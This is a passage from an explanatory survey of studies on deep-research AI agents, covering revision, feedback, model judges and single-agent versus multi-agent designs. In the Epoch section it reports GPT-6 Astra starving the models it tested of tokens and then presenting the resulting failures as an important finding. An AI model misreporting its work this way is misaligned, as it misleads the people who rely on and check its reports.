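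Each addition also made the system slower, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. But the version with a draft produced better reports after nine rounds of searching and revising than the version without one did after 20 searches, which suggests that the draft also makes the work more efficient. Its queries also covered more new ground. Han and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings of 200 pairs of reports, but they didn't measure whether citations supported the claims or whether the revisions removed anything useful.

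### What a finished report loses in revision

Chen and colleagues measured what revisions remove. They gave five research agents questions for which experts had listed the points a good report should cover. After each agent wrote a report, a language model acting as the user asked for one missing point, asked for a change of format such as more bullet points, or said only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." The agent then wrote a second version.

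When asked to add a missing point, they did so at least 90% of the time, and they usually made requested format changes too. But after a request to add one point, they lost or weakened an average of 31% of the points they had already covered. After a format request, which should not have affected the content, they damaged 21%.

Revision can make a report worse overall because it can damage more than it adds. Suppose there are 20 equally important points and the first version covers 12. The revision adds the requested point about nine times in ten, for an average gain of 0.9 points. It also damages 31% of the original 12, or about 3.7 points. If each damaged point loses half its credit, the loss is about 1.9 points, so coverage falls by roughly one point in 20, or five percentage points. In the study, coverage fell after revision for four of the five agents, by up to 11.5 percentage points.

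Some of the apparent damage could be noise, because a language model may grade the same passage differently the second time. But one agent damaged only 8.5% of its points when asked to reflect, so noise probably accounts for no more than that.

Citations also got worse. When OpenAI's o4-mini deep research added a missing point, its citation faithfulness fell by 10 to 17 percentage points. When asked to reflect, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

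Further rounds of revision did not fix this. When the user made one new request per round, Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests after the first revision but only 66% of all requests so far after the third, even though the earlier ones were still in its context. When the user asked for several changes at once, coverage rose more and the agents damaged less of the existing content. A user with five comments would therefore probably get a better result by sending them together.

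Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they turned the feedback into a detailed list of edits before giving it to the agent. In the other, they gave the report to a separate model, chosen for its ability to follow instructions, which edited the text and could search if necessary. For OpenAI's agent, the separate editor reduced the share of damaged points from 30% to 11%, and coverage rose by 5.1 percentage points instead of falling by 3.7. But citation faithfulness fell by 30 points, compared with 22 without the editor. Chen and colleagues say the causes are not yet fully understood.

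### Feedback on the research

Asking an agent to add one point doesn't explain why the agent missed it. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested advice about the research. They used a language model to try to infer what had gone wrong from the expert criteria a report had met and missed. If the report mentioned a topic but lacked specifics, for example, the research had probably been too shallow. The model then advised the agent on two or three areas to investigate and the kind of evidence to look for, without stating the missing facts.

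Three models ran in the same open-source scaffold on 50 research tasks. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of advice | After two rounds of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-reflection made almost no difference. The models searched more, but they didn't direct those searches at the gaps in their reports. DeepSeek's revised reports met 199 criteria that its first reports had missed, but missed 198 that the first reports had met.

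One round of advice raised the score of a GPT-4.1 report on detecting deepfakes from 50 to 79. The report had discussed regulation only in general terms. When told to look at the legislation itself, GPT-4.1 found the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and the date it would take effect. Advice didn't help when the agent couldn't find the evidence. On a question about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 failed to find a quarterly cash-flow figure needed for several calculations. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one, and the score fell from 14 to 10.

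These gains contrast with Chen and colleagues' results, although one of their agents used the same scaffold and mostly the same model, GPT-4.1-mini. That agent lost 5 to 12 points of coverage after a request for one missing item, but gained 15 here after advice on its research. The scoring differs, but the kind of feedback probably matters too. Broad advice gives an agent a chance to fix many failures in one revision, so the gains can outweigh the losses.

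In the second round, when fewer failures remained, GPT-4.1 lost 24% of the criteria it had already met, and its score fell by five points. Sabharwal and colleagues trace this to the scaffold, which repeats the whole process and writes a new report each time. From one version to the next, GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its cited web addresses and under 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek, which used far more computation, kept 54% of its addresses and 27% of its five-word sequences, and lost only 9% of the criteria.

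The advice in this study came from a model that had access to the marks, so it was better informed than most users' advice would be. For example, a manager who reads a report on deepfakes may not know that it should cite a particular law. Self-reflection is closer to what an agent can do by itself, and it failed for most agents in both studies.

Revision helped Han and colleagues' system, which revises after each search and so has a new piece of evidence for every revision. Its final writer also has all the earlier questions and answers, whereas an agent that starts again from the old report has to find much of its evidence a second time. But Han and colleagues compared whole reports and didn't count what was lost in revision, so the revisions may have damaged some passages while improving the report overall.

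The safest way to repair the paragraph on wages would be for the agent to search for the figure for the whole economy, change only the two sentences that depend on it, and check both against the release. None of these studies tested an agent that has to work this way, though Chen and colleagues' separate editor comes closest.

### Grades from models and the standard of professional work

Most of these scores come from language models. On DeepResearch Bench, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, a model writes criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It weights the headings according to the task, then compares the report with the reference. The benchmark checks citations separately.

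None of the four headings covers whether the claims are true. The paragraph on wages could do well on all of them because it is clear and relevant and draws a conclusion. Longer reports can also have an advantage. Chen and colleagues' study didn't penalise length, and Perplexity's agent had the best coverage in its first drafts, but its reports averaged 9,452 tokens, about twice as many as the others.

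Model judges can still be good at ranking reports. When Cheng and colleagues asked financial analysts to rate 50 reports, the automatic ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the analysts' overall satisfaction. But even the top-ranked report may not be good enough to use. Palmieri and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity, where GPT-4o beat human experts on a multiple-choice test by 91% to 72%, but in a separate test based on analysts' real work, no model produced reports of acceptable quality on complex cases.

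Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on its own work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

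Hong and colleagues don't take the 65% figure to mean that the models can do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A citation check would not catch this error, because the 22% figure was correct. Someone had to ask why the runs had failed. The models did reach the standard on one simple task, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

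In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

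On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. Checking a report against a list of required points can miss the last problem, because the report can include every point and still give the most important one a single line late in the text. The reliance on first attempts limits what a better scaffold can achieve, since being able to return to earlier steps helps only if the model uses that option. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which may partly explain why asking an agent to reflect on its report does so little to improve it.

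## Do the gains come from the stages or from more computation?

Mind2Report covered more than twice as many key points as the same model with ordinary search, but it took almost seven times as long. A sceptic could say that its outline and evidence checks contributed little to the result. The simpler system might have done just as well with the same amount of time to search, or with several attempts at the report. WebGPT's best-of-64 selection and Anthropic's figures on token use give this objection some support.

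### Three changes that usually come together

A research agent can differ from a single-pass system by searching in more rounds, by having explicit stages, such as a plan before the search or a review after the draft, or by using several agents, each with its own context window. These are separate choices. For example, one agent can plan, search and review in a single conversation, and five agents can each run one search without a plan. But each of the three changes usually adds computation.

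OpenRouter's BrowseComp test changed only the number of rounds, but many studies of research agents change two or three things at once. The workflow in *O-Researcher* (2026) splits a request into parts, has a separate agent research each part in parallel, and combines the findings in one report. Compared with prompting alone, it raised the score for comprehensiveness from 40.6 to 49.6 and for insight from 38.6 to 48.7. The plan, the division of labour or the additional searching could explain these gains. Adding steps did not always help, since a 10-step workflow improved comprehensiveness more than a 5-step or 20-step one.

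Ablations can have the same problem. *DAGent* (2026) describes a research agent that evaluates its results before it extends its plan. Without this kind of planning, its average score on three search benchmarks fell by 12 points, to 43.7%. But an agent without a planner may also search less, which could explain part of the drop.

### What counts as an equal budget

The simplest way to use more computation without adding stages is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. No attempt uses the output of another, so any gain comes from repetition alone.

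Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many votes a team of agents should have to beat. Suppose K agents answer a question over T rounds, and from the second round on, each one reads the others' latest messages before answering again. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt, the team uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. With three agents, two rounds, a prompt of 400 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, r is 0.2 and k is 7.2. A comparison with one attempt, or even with a vote among three, therefore favours the team.

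Two designs can rarely be matched exactly on resources, because they seldom use thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to tools such as search in the same proportions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore uses a one-sided rule: a team's gain counts only if the team beats a simpler system that had at least as much of the chosen resource. A study can rule out a gain if the simpler system did at least as well with no more of that resource.

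Majority voting works only for short answers. A vote among five research reports would produce no majority, so a model would have to read them all and write a combined version, which is a second stage.

### One agent against a team with the same thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. They tested both on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that each require several facts in sequence.

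The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers shared the budget and passed messages forward, and a final call combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered separately and criticised each other before another call gave the final answer. The table shows average accuracy across four models and both sets of questions.

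| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's re-analysis averages the two teams' results. On average, the teams led by 7.7 percentage points at 100 tokens, trailed by 1.2 at 500, and trailed by 2.3 to 3.5 at 1,000 or more. The lead at 100 tokens means little, because neither design could finish its reasoning in so few tokens. At the largest budgets debate nearly caught up, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue it led 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens.

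Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that team members write from C and pass on. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. In plain terms, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An agent with the full text could always write the same summary and answer from that, so at its best it does at least as well as an agent that has only the summary. The reverse isn't true, because nobody further along can recover what a summary leaves out.

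The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and real models don't. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The second test is more like a page of search results.

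For research, a more important condition of the inequality is that the messages come from text the single agent also has. A sub-agent that opens a page the single agent never reads can contribute information that isn't in C. This is the main reason for using sub-agents in research, but Tran and Kiela's experiment doesn't test it because their systems had no search or other tools.

With 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 MuSiQue questions correctly as a single agent but not as a sequential team, and 72 the other way around. The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. Sometimes this led the team to an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from what the question asked.

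### Why studies of agent teams disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 multi-agent set-ups from nine studies and found that much of the disagreement could come from what each study compared its teams with. In 123 cases, a team beat a single attempt by one model and the study also reported a vote among several attempts. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the vote.

In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' first answers 74.7%. The debate therefore improved on a single attempt by 4.5 points, but it was 3.2 points less accurate than a vote taken before the agents read each other's answers.

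Across all the studies, teams scored on average 5.1 points below votes and 1.2 points below single agents with a matched resource. These averages are rough because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the studies by a systematic search, six of the nine are sceptical audits, and one supplies 180 of the 516 set-ups. The studies also used different models and questions, so the choice of baseline may not be the only reason their results differ.

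*PACE* also tested dividing evidence among agents, using 200 puzzles that each involved choosing the best of four candidates on ten criteria. Five agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each saw four shared criteria, which pointed to the wrong candidate, and two of the other six. After a debate that used 23,604 tokens, they chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent that saw all ten criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. In 94% of puzzles, at least one agent failed to mention a criterion that it alone had to report. This is an extreme case of the siloed knowledge that worried Prateek, and a stronger model would probably share more.

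### Two tests with opposite results

*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested stages and separate roles together. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model filled all three roles in a team: a planner that set sub-goals, an executor that acted, and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled. The researchers gave this team and a single agent the same number of model calls for improving their prompts, then tested both on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place.

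The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Despite the paper's title, the two used equal computation only while the prompts were being improved. In the final test, the team showed no clear gain even though it made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. On a simulated shopping site, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be due to chance.

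The planner and critic contributed little. The search for better prompts left both of their prompts empty, and when the planner gave the executor a sub-goal, the executor's next action changed only 14% of the time. A small model may not be capable enough to perform three roles usefully, so the result may not carry over to current models. The tasks also didn't involve collecting evidence from the web.

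In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion. They tested each design at many sizes on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 70B, and estimated computing time from the calculations and the movement of data in memory. Using up to about 20 times the computation of a single attempt raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.7% with voting, 70.0% with debate and 71.4% with a mixture of agents, in which several copies of a model write answers and further copies combine them, possibly in several layers.

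Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this as the one positive result among the nine studies but notes that computation was comparable but not matched question by question. The margins are also small. With 1,000 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. Still, reading and combining several drafts may well use computation better than counting votes. A model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer did worse than a single attempt, much like the self-reflection of research agents. Because the models had no search, the study compares ways of reasoning about a question rather than researching it.

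### Budget tests that included search

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks closer to an analyst's work. Its six benchmarks include BrowseComp-Plus and a set of financial analysis tasks. The researchers gave a single agent and four kinds of agent team the same tools and prompts, and tried to equalise their computation.

The results depended heavily on the task. On web browsing, a team whose agents could message each other did 9.2% better than the single agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30% would rise to just under 33%. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better. On a planning game in which each move depended on earlier ones, every team did between 39% and 70% worse. This fits Anthropic's advice against using sub-agents for tasks whose parts depend on each other.

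The budgets were less equal than this design suggests. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, but stated no limit that stopped an individual run. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the team with a coordinator took 27.7. Each extra turn in a search task is a chance to read something new, so the teams' gains may come partly from more searching.

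*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also used BrowseComp-Plus. It compared six methods that automatically design a team of agents for a task with a vote among five attempts by one agent. The vote generally did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. This is evidence against letting software decide how to divide the work, but weaker evidence against workflows that people have designed for research. The comparison also favoured the single agent because the reported baseline was the best score across several runs.

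### RMIT's research agents at TREC 2026

The closest test of planning and review in report writing comes from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven research agents that wrote cited reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 requests. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 563 million documents instead of the live web.

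Four of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest did all its research and drafting in one conversation of up to 100 rounds, with no separate planning or review. The "research-first" agent began with two separate model calls, one to write a plan and one to list up to eight requirements from the request alone, and then did up to 40 rounds of research. The two "brief" agents started with a list of requirements. A reviewer checked their drafts, and the writer could then search again. These two differed mainly in how they searched. One chose between searching by meaning and by keyword, while the "hybrid" version always combined them.

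For 17 of the requests, and for another 25 in a second batch, assessors listed the points that a good report should contain. A model then judged which points each report fully supported. The table shows the share of essential points covered and the average number of searches and cost per report.

| Agent | Searches | Cost | Essential points, 17 requests | Essential points, 25 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
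| One conversation | 23.9 | $1.57 | 79.0% | 67.9% |
| Research-first | 31.4 | $2.82 | 89.2% | 68.4% |
| Brief and review | 26.4 | $2.36 | 82.4% | 69.1% |
| Brief and review, hybrid search | 22.6 | $2.16 | 89.2% | 69.1% |

The ten-point lead in the first batch shrinks when less important points are also counted. The plain agent then covered 86.1%, the research-first agent 88.7% and the hybrid agent 90.9%. In the second batch, the plain agent covered slightly more of all the points than the research-first agent, 70.5% against 70.2%. Zendel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four agents on any of six coverage measures. With so few requests, the test could have missed a moderate improvement from the stages.

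The research-first agent processed 81% more tokens than the plain one. If the staged agents had clearly won, the extra computation could have been one reason. The staged agents also received the passages before and after their top search results, which the plain agent did not. Zendel and colleagues say that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the workflow.

The plain agent is also a much stronger baseline than a system with one round of search. It searched about 24 times per report, and it may have been able to search again while writing, because research and drafting took place in the same conversation. The test therefore measures the value of separate planning and review stages, not the value of repeated searching.

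The choice of model mattered more than most of the stages. In development tests scored out of 3, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol as the writer with a weaker model lowered the score by 0.4 to 1.07. Ten of twelve changes to the workflow moved the score by no more than 0.07, equivalent to one point on one of the 15 test requests. The researchers also tried a stage that repaired the research-first agent's finished drafts, but dropped it because it lowered the scores.

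A review stage can also ruin a good report. One RMIT agent, which used the open model GLM-5, wrote a 922-word draft about rules on AI in hiring. The review called for adding a citation to the opening sentence and keeping everything else. The model returned only the corrected 21-word sentence, and the program accepted it as the whole report, which scored zero. The research and drafting had gone fine, and an automated comparison of the two versions' lengths could have caught the mistake.

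### Hand-built or learned stages

If a better model helps more than another stage, developers may eventually be able to drop most stages. OpenAI took this approach with deep research, which it trained to plan. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent's accuracy exceeded about 45%, and they titled the 2026 journal version of their paper *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found no such threshold in the comparisons collected for *PACE*. Tran and Kiela, however, tested several generations of Gemini and found that better models improved both designs without giving the sequential team a consistent lead.

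Huawei's *SearchArt* trains its model to search but still defends hand-built stages for long reports, because it argues that a single loop of reasoning and searching is reliable only for short questions. Forecasting results also support this approach. AuditForecast did better than a general agent with the same model, at a lower cost, and saved notes helped FutureSim's agents.

Jwalapuram and colleagues provide the most striking example of a task-specific scaffold. They built a set of problems in which a model receives tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and must work out who first reached a given profit or loss. In their hand-built workflow, one model call puts the problem into a structured form. Ordinary code then sends each investor's case to two agents, one to extract the prices and one to do the calculations, and compares the results. According to *PACE*, this workflow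 solved 96.5% of the problems with GPT-5, compared with 57.0% for a vote among five attempts and 20.2% to 63.0% for the automatically designed teams. It cost $555, while those teams cost $427 to $9,239.

Much of this success may come from the code. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends giving both sides the same tools, and a single agent that could write and run its own program might close much of the gap. The problems also came with all the data and a known sequence of steps, whereas an analyst has to find the data and often works out the steps along the way.

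The same study complicates the prediction that stronger models will no longer need scaffolds. The hand-built workflow offered a better combination of accuracy and cost than the alternatives with GPT-5, but not with the older GPT-4o. On hard mathematics questions, automatically designed teams clearly helped only the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model may need a certain level of ability to follow a complicated procedure well, so better models could make some stages more useful and others unnecessary.

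Developers can also keep a stage and train a model to carry it out. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes a planner based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. To test the plans separately from the writing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 answer research questions using plans from different models. Answers based on the small planner's plans were almost as good as those based on GPT-5's plans, and sometimes better. The training replaced a hand-written planning prompt, but the system still made a plan before writing the answer from it.
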